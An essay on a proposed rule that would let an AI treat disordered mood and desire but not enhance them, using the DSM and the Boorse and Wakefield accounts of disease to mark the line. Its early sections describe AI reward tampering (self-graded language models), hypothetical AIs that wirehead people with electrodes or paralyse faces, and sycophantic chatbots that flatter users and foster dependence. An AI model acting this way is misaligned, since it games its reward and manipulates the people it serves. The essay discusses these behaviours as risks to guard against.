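# Disease concepts as a limit on what an AI may do to mood and desire

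## A rule that lets an AI treat mood and desire but not enhance them

A treatment-only rule is a proposed limit on artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act on how people feel and what they want. Under the rule, an AI may restore a person's mood or desire when it is disordered, and may not improve it otherwise. An AI could lift someone out of severe depression, but it could not make a contented person steadily happier. The rule borrows a line that doctors and health insurers already draw between treating illness and enhancing the healthy, and so it inherits an old dispute in philosophy and psychiatry over what makes a condition a disorder. ("Disorder" here covers any pathological condition, mental or bodily, and "disease" means the same.)

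### Why an AI might go straight for pleasure

The rule is meant to address a worry about AI systems whose goal is human happiness. If engineers rewarded a very capable system for how happy people are, it could help people find friends, decent work and good medical care, but this is slow and often fails. It could also use drugs or electrodes to produce good feelings directly in the brain, without the things that normally cause them. AI researchers call this wireheading.

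The idea goes back to a 1954 experiment in which the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send current into the reward centres of their own brains. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a textbook chapter on dangers from AI, reports that rats pressed up to 7,000 times an hour, chose the current over food when hungry, and crossed electrified grids to reach the lever. Some kept going for 24 hours, until the researchers disconnected them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites similar effects in patients with brain electrodes, and counts hedonic drugs as another way to produce them.

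In most technical writing, wireheading means an AI tampering with its own reward signal. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models whose only reward was the grade they gave their own work. When the task was to summarise news articles, one model's grades climbed to about 0.95 out of 1 while the quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. They explain this by assuming that rewards run from 0 to 1, that honest work earns at most *r*, which is less than 1, and that tampering always earns 1. Tampering then beats honest work by at least 1 − *r* at every choice, however heavily the agent discounts the future.

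The same arithmetic applies to an AI that acts on people. If friendship and useful work bring someone to 0.7 on a scale of felt pleasure, and an electrode brings them to 1, an AI told to maximise pleasure will always choose the electrode. Unlike a model that cheats by giving itself top marks for bad summaries, this AI would be doing exactly what its instructions said, so the fault lies in the instructions.

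Better instructions are hard to write. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001 that AI should learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and take that as its reward. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, conceded that such a system might alter people so that they express more happiness. He gives the example of a machine that works for a human and then operates on the human's brain so that it gets the reward whether or not it helps. A more basic difficulty, which Bostrom (2014) described in *Superintelligence*, is that no programming language has "happiness" as a basic term, so a programmer must define it entirely in terms of things a computer can calculate.

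Patching a bad definition does not help much either. The technology-ethics institute IEET retells an example of Bostrom's in which programmers tell an AI to make people smile, and it paralyses their faces. When they forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. When they tell it to make people happy, it implants electrodes in their pleasure centres and leaves them on a "bliss loop". *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (2024) also uses the electrode case, which has become a stock example.

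### Systems that already act on mood

Today's AI systems mostly affect mood by talking. People talk to chatbots about their relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, and *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual training is poorly suited to these conversations. Human raters pick the answers they prefer, and training then makes similar answers more common. Raters tend to prefer a soothing answer, even when a less welcome one would have done more good a month later.

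*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, including where users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. Users also trusted the flattering models more. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models flatter more when the user brings emotion into the conversation, which is when a person is most likely to want help with mood. These programs optimise for approval, a rough stand-in for happiness, and have no access to anyone's reward centres, but they show the same tendency to take the quick route.

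Brain stimulators can change mood without conversation. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes and clinicians adjust the current from outside the body. Researchers have also tried devices for depression that read brain activity and adjust the current automatically.

Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer an optional chatbot mode that is trained and tested for long-term well-being, in a deliberately non-clinical sense, and that the user can overrule. This is nearly the opposite of a treatment-only rule, because the AI would try to improve the lives of healthy people, with consent and disclosure as safeguards. Those safeguards may be enough for a chatbot, but consent is a weaker protection against an electrode, because a person under constant stimulation would presumably keep consenting.

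### The gate and the target

A treatment-only rule seems like a solution because it gives the AI a job it can finish instead of an open-ended goal. The rule has two parts, a gate and a target. The gate allows the AI to treat only people whose mood or desire is disordered. The target is the baseline at which treatment stops, such as the population's average or the person's own earlier state.

The rule needs both a gate, which requires a diagnosis before the AI may intervene, and a target, which limits the AI to restoring the person's usual state. With only the gate, an AI could treat a diagnosis of depression as permission to take the patient past contentment into permanent elation. If the rule had only the target, the AI could restore anyone's usual cheerfulness, including that of someone with every reason to be miserable in a bad marriage.

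Desire needs both limits as much as mood does. An AI that aims to make people satisfied can give them what they want, but it may find it much easier to change their desires to fit the world as it is.

The treatment-only rule also depends on the definition of "disorder", which a programmer would have to supply, just as Bostrom's programmer had to define "happiness". Language models have made such words easier to code because they learn ordinary usage from text. But ordinary usage does little to settle what a word covers when people disagree about it.

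### Treatment and enhancement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2026) gives the standard definition of enhancement as the use of biomedical means to improve human form or functioning beyond what restoring or sustaining health requires. Under this definition, someone who takes corticosteroids for an allergy and breathes normally again has had treatment.

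Whether an intervention counts as treatment or enhancement depends on its use, so the same tool can serve either purpose. Surgery to strengthen an ankle treats an injured cyclist but enhances a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage. A treatment-only rule therefore cannot be a list of forbidden devices. An AI with an electrode for treating depression already has the equipment for wireheading, and only the concept of disorder keeps it from using the electrode that way. Tools can also move from enhancement to treatment. The encyclopedia cites work by Moseley and Fröhlich (2025) on brain stimulation that developers first tested on healthy people to see whether it boosted creativity, and that later became a therapy.

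The standard definition also leaves out conversation, which is not biomedical. Under that definition, a chatbot that talked a healthy user into lasting elation would not be enhancing the user. The treatment-only rule needs a wider definition of enhancement, as any improvement in a person's state beyond what restoring health requires. Applied strictly, the rule would then forbid an AI from telling a joke to someone in good spirits. It is more plausible as a limit on interventions that target mood or desire itself and bypass its ordinary causes.

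The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes three ways to distinguish treatment from enhancement. Treatment may be whatever the medical profession's standards endorse, whatever returns people to normal functioning, or whatever addresses a condition that a doctor can diagnose. The treatment-only rule uses diagnosis to decide when an AI may intervene and normal functioning as the goal of the intervention, but the two may not agree. For example, a patient can stop meeting the criteria for depression while still feeling much worse than before the illness began.

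### The DSM: lists of symptoms and a general definition

The rule needs a way to distinguish treatment from enhancement, and an obvious source is the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association first published in 1952. The current version, DSM-5-TR, is the 2022 text revision of the fifth edition. It contains criteria for each diagnosis and a separate general definition of mental disorder.

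The criteria are mostly lists of symptoms. According to *Toward psychiatry as a 'human' science of mind*, a diagnosis of major depressive disorder requires five of nine symptoms nearly every day for at least two weeks. The nine include insomnia, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness and recurrent thoughts of death. At least one of the five must be depressed mood or a loss of interest or pleasure, so this one diagnosis covers both mood and desire.

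The American Psychiatric Association, which publishes the manual, warns against applying a list like this mechanically. In *Use of the Manual* (2022), it describes the criteria as guidelines for trained clinicians and says that ticking off symptoms is not sufficient for a diagnosis. A person who falls short of the full criteria for every disorder can still receive an "other specified" or "unspecified" diagnosis if the symptoms cause clinically significant distress or impairment. The association calls assessing that threshold "an inherently difficult clinical judgment".

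The general definition in DSM-5 and DSM-5-TR is meant to state what all the diagnoses have in common. It defines a mental disorder as a syndrome with a "clinically significant disturbance in an individual's cognition, emotion regulation, or behavior". The disturbance must reflect "a dysfunction in the psychological, biological, or developmental processes" that underlie mental functioning. Disorders are "usually associated" with significant distress or disability. An expectable or culturally approved response to a common stressor or loss, such as a death in the family, is not a disorder. Socially deviant behaviour and conflicts between a person and society are not disorders either, unless they result from a dysfunction in the person.

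*Definitions of "Mental Disorder" from DSM-III to DSM-5* (Vacca, Mura and colleagues, 2025) compares the six versions of this wording that the manual has carried since 1980. The third edition referred only to "an inference" that a dysfunction was present, while later editions required a dysfunction. DSM-IV also required a condition to involve distress, disability or a raised risk of something bad, but DSM-5 weakened this harm requirement to "usually".

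None of the six versions explains what a dysfunction is. Vacca and colleagues quote one critic, Troisi, who complains that the DSM-5 definition is circular because a disorder reflects a dysfunction and the presence of a dysfunction defines a disorder. This may not matter much to a clinician with a patient in the room, but an AI that has to decide whom it may treat could not use the definition to check its answer.

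### Four tests for a concept of disorder

A concept of disorder can work well for insurance forms or medical research and still be useless for the treatment-only rule, which requires a concept that passes four tests.

The rule's verdicts on what counts as a disorder must not depend on what the AI is trying to achieve. An AI that gains from every diagnosis has a motive to find disorder everywhere, and some definitions would make that easy. The World Health Organization's 1948 constitution, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health*, defines health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being". Hardly anyone is healthy by that standard. An AI that treated ill health until none remained would be maximising well-being, so the rule would not stop it from enhancing mood and desire. The DSM's appeals to clinical judgement raise a milder form of the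 same problem if the AI does the judging.

The disease concept must include severe depression and similar suffering, because relieving it is the point of allowing treatment. Many mental disorders have no clear biological markers, so a concept limited to proven brain faults would exclude many of the people the rule is meant to help. Bergner and Bunford, two critics whom Vacca and colleagues discuss, make roughly this objection to DSM-5, arguing that clinicians could hardly diagnose anyone if they had to establish an underlying dysfunction first.

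The concept must also exclude raising the mood of well people without limit. This test applies to the target as well as the gate, and the result depends heavily on whose functioning is the standard of health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on enhancement considers using the best-functioning people as the standard. Bringing everyone else up to their level would then count as health care, and only capacities that no human has ever had would count as enhancement. Under that standard, an AI could treat the entire population until everyone was as cheerful as the most cheerful person alive. A concept that occasionally let an AI cheer up someone who was merely gloomy would be a much smaller failure, as long as it still limited how far the AI could raise mood.

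Finally, the concept must not change whenever a committee revises a manual. The American Psychiatric Association's planning committee has proposed a new structure for the DSM and a new name, the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual* (*APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM*, 2026). Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that the next edition will be a "living document" with regular updates.

However, some changes to the manual have been corrections. The first edition classed homosexuality as a disorder, and an AI that followed it could have described altering a gay man's desires as treatment. The test must therefore allow changes in what an AI may do to people, but not when only the wording has changed and neither the people nor what anyone knows about them is different.

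Better treatments can also move the line between treatment and enhancement. In *What is a mental disorder?*, Stein, Palk and Kendler (2021) examine hard cases from the work on DSM-5, including mild neurocognitive disorder, which critics say risks turning the ordinary forgetfulness of age into an illness. They argue that the diagnosis will become more useful as effective and affordable treatments appear, and that decisions about what goes into the manual may partly reflect which treatments exist. That is reasonable enough for human doctors, but it creates a feedback loop for an AI that invents treatments, because each new way of lifting mood strengthens the case for a diagnosis that would permit its use.

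Philosophers have developed three main kinds of account that could supply the missing concept of disorder. Christopher Boorse's biostatistical account defines a disorder as biological function below the statistically normal level for one's species, sex and age. On Jerome Wakefield's harmful-dysfunction account, a person has a disorder when an evolved mechanism fails to do what natural selection shaped it to do and this harms the person. On value-laden accounts, calling a condition a disorder is wholly or mainly a judgment that it is bad.

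## Disorder as statistically subnormal function

In the 1970s most philosophers who wrote about health thought that calling a condition a disease partly meant judging it bad or asking doctors to deal with it. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, argued instead that disease is a matter of biological fact. If he is right, the treatment-only rule could rest on something an AI can measure, which doesn't change with anyone's wishes or the AI's own goal.

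### From reference class to disease

Boorse starts with a reference class, the group with which doctors compare a person. Its members' bodies must work in much the same way. Because bodies differ by sex and change with age, he defines the class as an age group of one sex of one species, such as girls aged seven to nine.

Within that class, a normal function of a body part is a contribution it typically makes to the individual's survival and reproduction. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is a function, because the sound doesn't help keep anyone alive. The contribution must be typical, so if a squirrel's tail happens to catch in a crack and stops the animal from running under a car, protection from cars does not become a function of squirrel tails.

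A person is healthy when every internal part is ready to perform all its normal functions, on the occasions that typically call for them, with at least typical efficiency. A disease is an internal state that reduces one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency. The definition refers to readiness because the body needs many functions only now and then. For example, blood needs to clot only after a wound, but a haemophiliac who is never wounded still has a disease.

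"Typical" is a statistical term here. If we graph how efficiently a part works in each member of the reference class, disease begins at a chosen distance below the mean. There is no matching disease at the top, so a distance runner's unusually strong heart is healthy. But efficiency is different from output. A thyroid gland that produces too much hormone does as much damage as one that produces too little, because its function is to secrete the amount the body currently needs. In Boorse's sense of the word, "there is no such thing as excessive function".

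### A concept without values

Boorse calls this concept value-free because biologists can determine whether a part helps an organism survive, and whether its performance is typical, without making value judgments. On his account, shortness within the normal range is not a disease, even though it can make a life worse than a mild allergy does. Cowpox is a disease even in someone it protects from smallpox. This is a minority position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that recent philosophers tend to see disease concepts as a mixture of biological fact and value judgment.

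The concept is also independent of treatment. In *Boundaries of Disease*, Boorse (2023) criticises modern definitions of high cholesterol and similar conditions for ignoring this. One expert report considered the cost-effectiveness of drugs when setting its categories, and noted that falling prices would justify treating people at lower risk. Boorse objects that if those categories defined a disease, whether a patient had it would depend on the cost of curing it, and a country could abolish all disease by abolishing its health budget.

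This independence is an advantage in a rule that governs an inventive AI, because it prevents the feedback loop between treatments and diagnoses that Stein, Palk and Kendler's view would allow.

Boorse also observes that repairs to the body all lead back towards the species norm, while improvements beyond it lead in different directions. Nobody can become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter their body permits, and choosing between them takes a judgment about how to live. The same is presumably true of temperament. Calm contentment and restless enthusiasm are both better than misery, but an AI that stopped at the norm would not have to choose between them on anyone's behalf.

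### Harmless diseases and "disease-plus"

Because the concept leaves values out, it covers many conditions that nobody would bother to treat. Wakefield (2014) argued that a dysfunction is not a disorder unless it also harms the person. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, replied with examples of conditions that doctors call diseases although they do no harm, or none yet.

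Some of these diseases are subclinical, meaning that neither the patient nor a doctor can detect them from their effects. Pathologists define emphysema by damage to the air spaces of the lungs, and Boorse concludes from autopsy reports that close to half the population has it. Most of these people will never notice, since symptoms appear only when at least a third of the working lung tissue has failed. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys more than 90% of the insulin-producing cells before the classic signs appear.

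Other examples are visible but trivial. Warts and cherry angiomas (tiny red dots formed by dilated blood vessels) are usually harmless, yet the World Health Organization's classification puts them in chapters with "diseases" in the title. Wakefield has a cherry angioma on his abdomen and thinks nobody would seriously consider it a disorder.

These examples are strong evidence of how doctors use the word for bodily conditions. They are weaker evidence of how it is used in psychiatry, where the DSM usually associates disorder with distress or disability. Boorse keeps his account and takes the mismatch as a reason to doubt psychiatry's standing as a medical specialty.

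Counting harmless subnormal function as disease weakens the treatment-only rule. Mood depends on many parts of the brain, and an AI that could measure each part separately would find a subnormal one in most people. Suppose disorder begins two standard deviations below the mean, a threshold that about 2.3% of people fall below on a bell curve. If mood depended on 30 parts that varied independently, half of all people would have at least one part below the threshold. With 100 parts, 90% would. Real parts often vary together, which would lower these figures, but a rule that allowed treatment for any subnormal part would still exclude few people.

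Boorse's remedy is to add criteria to the basic concept. He calls these "disease-plus" concepts, and his examples include harmful disease, treatable disease and disease that insurance should cover. He keeps the value-free concept as a requirement, to block "the subversion of medicine by political rhetoric or normative eccentricity". The limit on an AI could be a disease-plus concept, such as subnormal function that causes suffering and that the patient wants treated. Each added criterion can only reduce the number of people the AI may treat, so value judgments could not make it permissible to treat someone who had no dysfunction.

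### What mood does for survival and reproduction

Boorse left psychological examples out of his 1977 argument because they were too controversial, but accepted that a legitimate concept of mental health must closely follow the concept of physical health. Applying his definitions to mood therefore takes some guesswork about what mood is for.

Pleasure presumably helps people to survive and reproduce by drawing them towards food, sex and company. How low mood helps is less obvious, but a common suggestion is that it makes people abandon failing efforts, save energy and avoid further risks after a defeat. If so, low mood has a normal function, and loss should trigger it much as a wound should trigger clotting.

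On this view, a mood system is healthy if it responds suitably to events, so a high average mood does not prove health. A person who could never feel low would have a disorder even in a life without losses, just as a haemophiliac who is never injured still has one. A person whose electrode delivered constant bliss would also have a disorder, because pleasure that never varies cannot guide a person's choices. The hungry rats that chose electric current over food are an extreme case. The account therefore rules out wireheading both because well people do not qualify for treatment and because the electrode would itself cause a disease.

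Severe depression fits the definition well. If someone stops eating and sleeping, withdraws from other people and thinks of suicide, their mood system is contributing very little to survival or reproduction, whatever the underlying fault turns out to be. Milder cases fit less clearly. A woman who takes little pleasure in anything, but who eats, works and brings up her children, may be as likely as her neighbours to survive and reproduce. Her unhappiness does not settle whether she has a disorder, because Boorse regards suffering as neither necessary nor sufficient for disease, since early cancers may cause none and normal childbirth causes a great deal.

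An AI would also have trouble distinguishing a disorder from a temperament. Boorse describes a man who cannot lift a heavy weight. He may be an ordinary man of modest strength, or a strong man with Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands fail. A doctor can tell which by testing the glands. Similarly, one of two equally gloomy people could have a disorder while the other has a gloomy temperament, but no comparable test exists for mood.

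### Who sets the cut-off

Boorse concedes that the distance below the mean at which disease begins "can only be conventionally chosen". He thinks this rarely matters, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. It matters a lot for a trait such as mood, which varies continuously. On a bell curve, a cut-off two standard deviations below the mean includes 2.3% of people, and a cut-off at one and a half includes 6.7%. In a country of 100 million adults, moving from the first cut-off to the second would make another 4.4 million people eligible for treatment.

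Medical committees have made larger changes than that. Boorse reproduces figures showing that when the threshold for high cholesterol fell from 240 to 200, the number of Americans above it rose from 49 million to 92 million. He does, however, require typical function to include at least the middle half of the population, so no level of functioning above the 25th percentile can be a disease in itself. Whoever sets the cut-off could still classify up to a quarter of the population as diseased for each function, and the AI should clearly not make that choice.

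If normal means typical, misery could also count as normal if it were widespread. Suppose that an inherited fault left most people listless and joyless from the age of 60. They would be functioning typically for their age, and the AI would have to leave them alone. Boorse accepts this kind of result for the ordinary decline of old age, but he proposes an exception for damage from outside. If environmental agents limit a functional ability, the result is a disease even when everyone has it, as with lungs irritated by polluted air. Mass depression from lead in the water would therefore qualify for treatment. Mass unhappiness from poverty or war is harder to classify, because it may be the normal response of a healthy mood system.

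In *Reframing the Disease Debate and Defending the Biostatistical Theory* (2014), the physician and philosopher Peter Schwartz asks when a sense of hopelessness becomes extreme enough to be pathological. He argues that the share of people who have a condition cannot settle this, since some diseases are very common, and that the severity of its consequences should count too. He admits that any line will be somewhat arbitrary, but so are the legal lines around fraud and negligence, and courts still use those to send people to prison. He also thinks a definition of disease should be a proposal about how to use the word in future. That suits a rule for AI, because the people writing it would be choosing a definition for a purpose and would not need to match existing usage exactly.

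In *Health and Functional Efficiency*, Hausman (2014) offers a repair that keeps more of the original account. He argues that biologists must judge which ways of functioning are more efficient before they can count how many people function at each level. One way of functioning is more efficient than another if it makes a system more likely to achieve its goal. A table of hormone levels, for example, cannot show whether an overactive thyroid is working better or worse than an underactive one, and a table of mood scores would have the same defect.

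On Hausman's reading, statistics serve only to identify the median as an adequate level of functioning. A part is diseased if it works appreciably worse than the median, however many people are affected, so hay fever can be common and still be a disease. He also judges functioning against "benchmark" environments, which are widespread, long-lasting and stable, so scurvy is still a disease in a place where nobody gets vitamin C.

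Hausman changes the original account in two ways. Functioning that seriously threatens a system's goals is pathological however common it is, unless better functioning is extremely rare. And if the best possible functioning is readily attainable, it defines health even when few people have it, as with teeth without decay. He sets mental illness aside, but the first change would help classify widespread misery, since depression that stopped most people from eating would count as a disease.

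The point about teeth is riskier in a rule for AI. A technology that made ideal mood easy to attain might make everyone's ordinary mood count as ill health. The benchmark requirement would delay this, but perhaps only until the technology had been in general use for a few generations. The risk would also depend heavily on whether "ideal" meant the most responsive mood or the happiest.

### A norm that moves when the AI treats people

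Treatment complicates the choice of cut-off when it changes the population that supplies the norm. Suppose that mood follows a bell curve and, for simplicity, that a mood score measures how well the mood system works. Disorder begins two standard deviations below the mean, so 2.28% of people count as disordered. An AI raises all of them to the mean and then recalculates the cut-off.

Because the lowest scores have gone, the mean rises from 0 to 0.054 and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.931. The new cut-off, two standard deviations below the mean, is 0.054 − 2 × 0.931, or about −1.81 in the original units. About 1.26% of people are between −2.00 and −1.81, so they now have a disorder even though they feel exactly as they did before.

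The AI can treat these people too, raise them to the new mean and recalculate again:

| Round | Cut-off | People who newly qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.00 | 2.28% |
| 2 | −1.81 | 1.26% |
| 3 | −1.73 | 0.65% |
| 4 | −1.69 | 0.34% |
| Eventually | −1.65 | 4.9% in total |

The process slows and stops at about −1.65. By then the AI has treated more than twice as many people as it would have with the original cut-off, but average mood has risen by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The moving norm undermines the idea of a stable diagnosis, but it does not make everyone elated.

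That result depends on measuring the cut-off in standard deviations. If disorder meant being in the lowest 2.28% of the population, some people would always count as disordered. The AI would lift that group to the mean, which would raise the mean, and then start on the next group. In the long run, this would have the same effect as taking the best-functioning people as the standard of health.

Hausman rejects this reading of disease as a fixed share of the population, and his version works much better. Raising people from far below the median to the median does not change the median. If disorder begins at a fixed distance below the median, the cut-off therefore stays at −2.00 and nobody newly qualifies as disordered.

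The AI could also raise patients to the lower edge of the normal range instead of to the mean, since Boorse's definition already counts a person there as healthy. If the cut-off is defined in standard deviations, it would then settle at about −1.94. Patients would need further small doses as the cut-off rose, and they would remain among the least happy people in the population.

### Taking the norm from a fixed population

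The simplest reply to the moving norm is to stop recalculating it. Medicine already uses some fixed norms. Doctors diagnose osteoporosis by comparing a woman's bone density with that of healthy young women, and judge whether children are obese by comparing them with American children measured between 1963 and 1970. With a fixed norm for mood, the cut-off would stay at −2.00. The AI would treat 2.28% of people, then no one else until another person fell ill.

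Somebody must still choose the population, and this choice could matter more than the drift it prevents. A sample taken just after a war would probably set a low standard. Boorse prefers a long stretch of the species' history because he holds that a species' design changes only over evolutionary time. An AI could do little to shift a norm based on such a long period.

However, a historical norm might imply that almost everyone alive has a disease, and Boorse thinks we should not be afraid to say so. He cites Law and Wald's estimates that systolic blood pressure at age 60 averaged 110 in prehistoric societies and averages 145 in modern Western ones. Fewer than 1% of Westerners are below the prehistoric average. If our ancestors' moods were better than ours to a similar degree, the AI could treat whole countries, but many people who now have depression would count as normal if our ancestors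 were often wretched. Nobody measured prehistoric moods, so we would have to guess at them to decide what the AI may do.

A sample of people whose moods researchers measured at a known date seems a better basis for the rule. Humans would have to choose the sample and decide when to replace it. The baseline would then be a convention rather than the fact about the species that Boorse wanted, but a visible convention is easier to supervise than an estimate of life in the Stone Age.

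### What the AI could and could not treat

If the norm is fixed and a disorder must also cause harm, the AI would be allowed to treat severe depression. It could also treat mania, because a mood that stays high whatever happens is about as bad for survival as one that stays low, and it could restore the appetite of a patient who had stopped wanting food. It would not be allowed to make a contented person elated, or to remove a struggling musician's ambition so that she was satisfied with her present life.

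Some refusals would seem arbitrary. The AI would have to refuse to help a man 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, but it could raise his neighbour from 2.1 below to the mean, which would move the neighbour past him and almost half the population.

The cause of a low mood would sometimes matter more than its level. In Schwartz's example, removing lead from a home is a proper task for public health even if it raises a child's IQ from 120 to 130, whereas a pill that raised a healthy child's IQ from 90 to 120 would be an enhancement. By the same reasoning, an AI would be allowed to reverse the effects of a toxin that had reduced a very cheerful man to average spirits, but not to brighten someone who had always been a little gloomy. Boorse's exception for environmental damage supports this result, but a cut-off on a mood scale would not, because the poisoned man's score would be normal.

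The woman who takes little pleasure in life but functions as well as her neighbours would also go without help, however much she wanted it. Boorse would probably not see this as an objection to his definition, since he denies that the concept of disease was meant for deciding whom doctors should treat.

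## Disorder as the harmful failure of an evolved mechanism

Wakefield's account gives the woman who takes little pleasure in life a better chance of treatment than Boorse's, which compares her with other women her age. Wakefield asks whether a mechanism in her has stopped doing what natural selection shaped it to do, and whether she is worse off as a result. If pleasure evolved to respond to food, company and success, and hers does not respond, she has a disorder, even if she holds down a job and most of her neighbours feel the same way.

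### Dysfunction and harm

Wakefield set out this account in a 1992 paper and calls it the harmful dysfunction analysis. A disorder must meet two conditions.

The dysfunction condition is factual. A dysfunction is a mechanism's failure to perform its natural function, which is the effect that explains why the mechanism exists. Hearts exist because ancestors whose hearts pumped blood well left more descendants, so pumping is the heart's function. Wakefield argued that natural selection is the only known process by which an effect can explain the mechanism that produces it, so a claim about function is a claim about evolutionary history. Wakefield (2014) notes in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1* that people also use "dysfunction" more loosely, as when they call a marriage dysfunctional, which needn't involve the failure of any part of either spouse.

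The harm condition is a value judgment. In *Does the harm component of the harmful dysfunction analysis need rethinking?*, Wakefield and Conrad (2019) describe it as harm to the individual "as evaluated by social values". To establish harm, we ask what the person's society counts as bad for someone, such as constant pain or being unable to work.

Post-traumatic stress disorder is one of Wakefield's examples. Lilienfeld and Marino (1995), in *Mental Disorder as a Roschian Concept*, quote his reasoning that the patient's coping mechanisms have often failed to restore equilibrium even months or years after the danger has gone, and that the reactions are far out of proportion to any danger that remains. Terror during an attack is just as unpleasant, but on his account it isn't a disorder, because fear evolved as a response to danger.

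Sadness works the same way. A man who is miserable because his marriage is bad, and who would cheer up if it improved, suffers harm but has no dysfunction. If he stayed miserable for a year after it improved, we would have some reason to think a mechanism had failed.

### Whether a disorder must be harmful

Boorse thinks dysfunction is enough for disease, and cites warts and silent lung damage as examples. In his 2014 paper, Wakefield gives four counterexamples where he thinks medicine recognises a dysfunction but no disorder: healthy carriers of an infection, people who are HIV-positive, people with benign mutations, and people with situs inversus totalis, whose internal organs mirror the usual arrangement.

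Wakefield also thinks Boorse confuses a diseased part with a diseased person. Pathologists find abnormal tissue at every level of the body, but they don't conclude that everyone who has it is unhealthy. Boorse can reply that pathologists use a theoretical concept of disease, while clinicians use a practical one that adds values. Wakefield objects that Boorse has no systematic evidence for two concepts, and that clinicians, who make up most of the profession, seem to use a concept that includes harm.

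Wakefield and Conrad later defended the harm condition in *Harm as a necessary component of the concept of medical disorder*, responding to Muckler and Taylor, who wanted a value-free concept. The philosopher Neil Feit called the defence largely successful, though he leans towards the value-free side himself.

Other philosophers accept that values matter but disagree about whose. Powell and Scarffe would count a dysfunction as a disease only if it is, or would be, "properly disvalued", so a society's mistaken values would not count. Wakefield and Conrad reply that the proposal involves a misinterpretation. Dussault (2021), in *The harmful-dysfunction account of disorder, individual versus social values*, raises the separate problem that harm seems to vary much more from person to person than disorder does. A composer and an accountant might lose the same ability to enjoy music, and only the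 composer would be much worse off.

This dispute matters less for an AI than for a theory of medicine, because the harm condition, like Boorse's "disease-plus" criteria, can only reduce the number of people who qualify. Social disapproval of homosexuality, for example, could not make it a disorder without a dysfunction. Requiring that the patient want treatment would also stop an AI from imposing society's idea of harm on someone who is content. The limit on what an AI may do therefore depends mostly on what counts as a dysfunction.

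### What the account offers the rule

The account seems well suited to a treatment-only rule. Under it, someone whose sadness works as it evolved to work has no disorder, so the line between illness and unhappiness falls where most people would want an AI to draw it.

Wakefield's account also solves the problem of the moving norm, because neither an AI that cheers people up nor a committee that revises a diagnostic manual can change what selection did to human ancestors. Wakefield argues that both his account and Boorse's give grounds for criticising psychiatry when it treats normal variation as illness. The same fixed standard could restrain an AI that stood to gain from finding illness.

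On this account, treatment should continue until the mechanism responds to events again. A woman who recovered from depression might then be sad about her debts, and the AI would have to leave that sadness alone. It also could not make her permanently elated, because that would break the mechanism it had just repaired.

These advantages depend on knowing what a mechanism evolved to do and whether it is failing in a given person. The psychologist Lilienfeld and the biologist Marino argue that these questions often have no factual answer.

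### Capacities that selection never shaped

Some of the mind's most valuable capacities are probably evolutionary by-products. Lilienfeld and Marino list music, arithmetic and religion among them. Yet neurologists recognise acalculia, an inability to calculate, and amusia, an inability to perceive or produce music, as disorders. If no mechanism evolved for arithmetic, it is hard to see which evolved mechanism has failed in someone with acalculia.

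Wakefield answered in 1999 that the harm can be an indirect result of the dysfunction. The brain did not evolve to calculate, but when all its systems work, people can learn to calculate as a side effect. If someone can't learn despite good teaching and real effort, some underlying system is presumably failing to do what it evolved to do.

Lilienfeld and Marino (1999), in *Essentialism Revisited*, think this reply would produce far too many disorders. Someone who loses the use of both arms can't cook, bathe or get dressed, and by the same reasoning would have "cooking disorder", "bathing disorder" and "dressing disorder". A blind person who never learned to read print would have a reading disorder. This seems to be mainly an objection about names. The person with paralysed arms does have a disorder, and the number of labels a manual gives it makes little difference to Wakefield's definition.

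The indirect link is dangerous for the rule, however. Arthritis involves a dysfunction in the joints, and it makes many people miserable. If an AI may treat any harm that a dysfunction causes, it may lift the mood of anyone whose unhappiness traces back to a bad knee or some other fault in the body. The rule would need to let the AI alter mood only when a mechanism of mood has failed, so that if a painful knee made someone miserable, the AI would have to treat the knee.

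### Variation without a boundary

Selection also leaves people very different from one another. Lilienfeld and Marino describe three patterns it can produce in a trait. It may favour values on one side of a threshold and work against those on the other. It may favour two values and work against those between them. In the third and probably most common pattern, stabilising selection, middling values do best and others do gradually worse the further they are from the middle.

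A threshold or two separate peaks would give a natural boundary between normal function and disorder, but under stabilising selection the change is gradual. Lilienfeld and Marino think this is true of blood pressure, blood sugar and proneness to anxiety, and of most or all mood disorders.

Wakefield replies that a concept can have a vague boundary and still apply clearly to most cases, as the concept of diabetes does. Lilienfeld and Marino answer that a vague boundary is different from no boundary. Doctors can always agree on a cut-off for blood pressure, but that doesn't show that evolution produced one.

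Even an extreme value of a trait may not mean that an evolved mechanism has failed. One hypothesis is that selection keeps a small number of fearless, manipulative people in every population, because cheating benefits the cheater while it is rare. The best setting for a mechanism may also depend on other facts about the person. Someone with poor coping resources might need longer to recover from a trauma, so no single number of months would separate a normal recovery from a disordered one.

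This objection seems right about traits that vary continuously, and it makes the account less attractive. People would have to choose a cut-off for the middle of the slope, as under Boorse's account. But the evolutionary account still helps at the extremes. A person who has not eaten properly or felt any pleasure for six months is so far down the slope that nobody needs to know exactly where disorder begins.

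### Symptoms that may be working defences

Many symptoms protect the body. Vomiting expels poison, and fever and coughing help fight infection. Lilienfeld and Marino argue that some recognised disorders, such as flu, consist mostly of these defences, so no evolved mechanism has failed.

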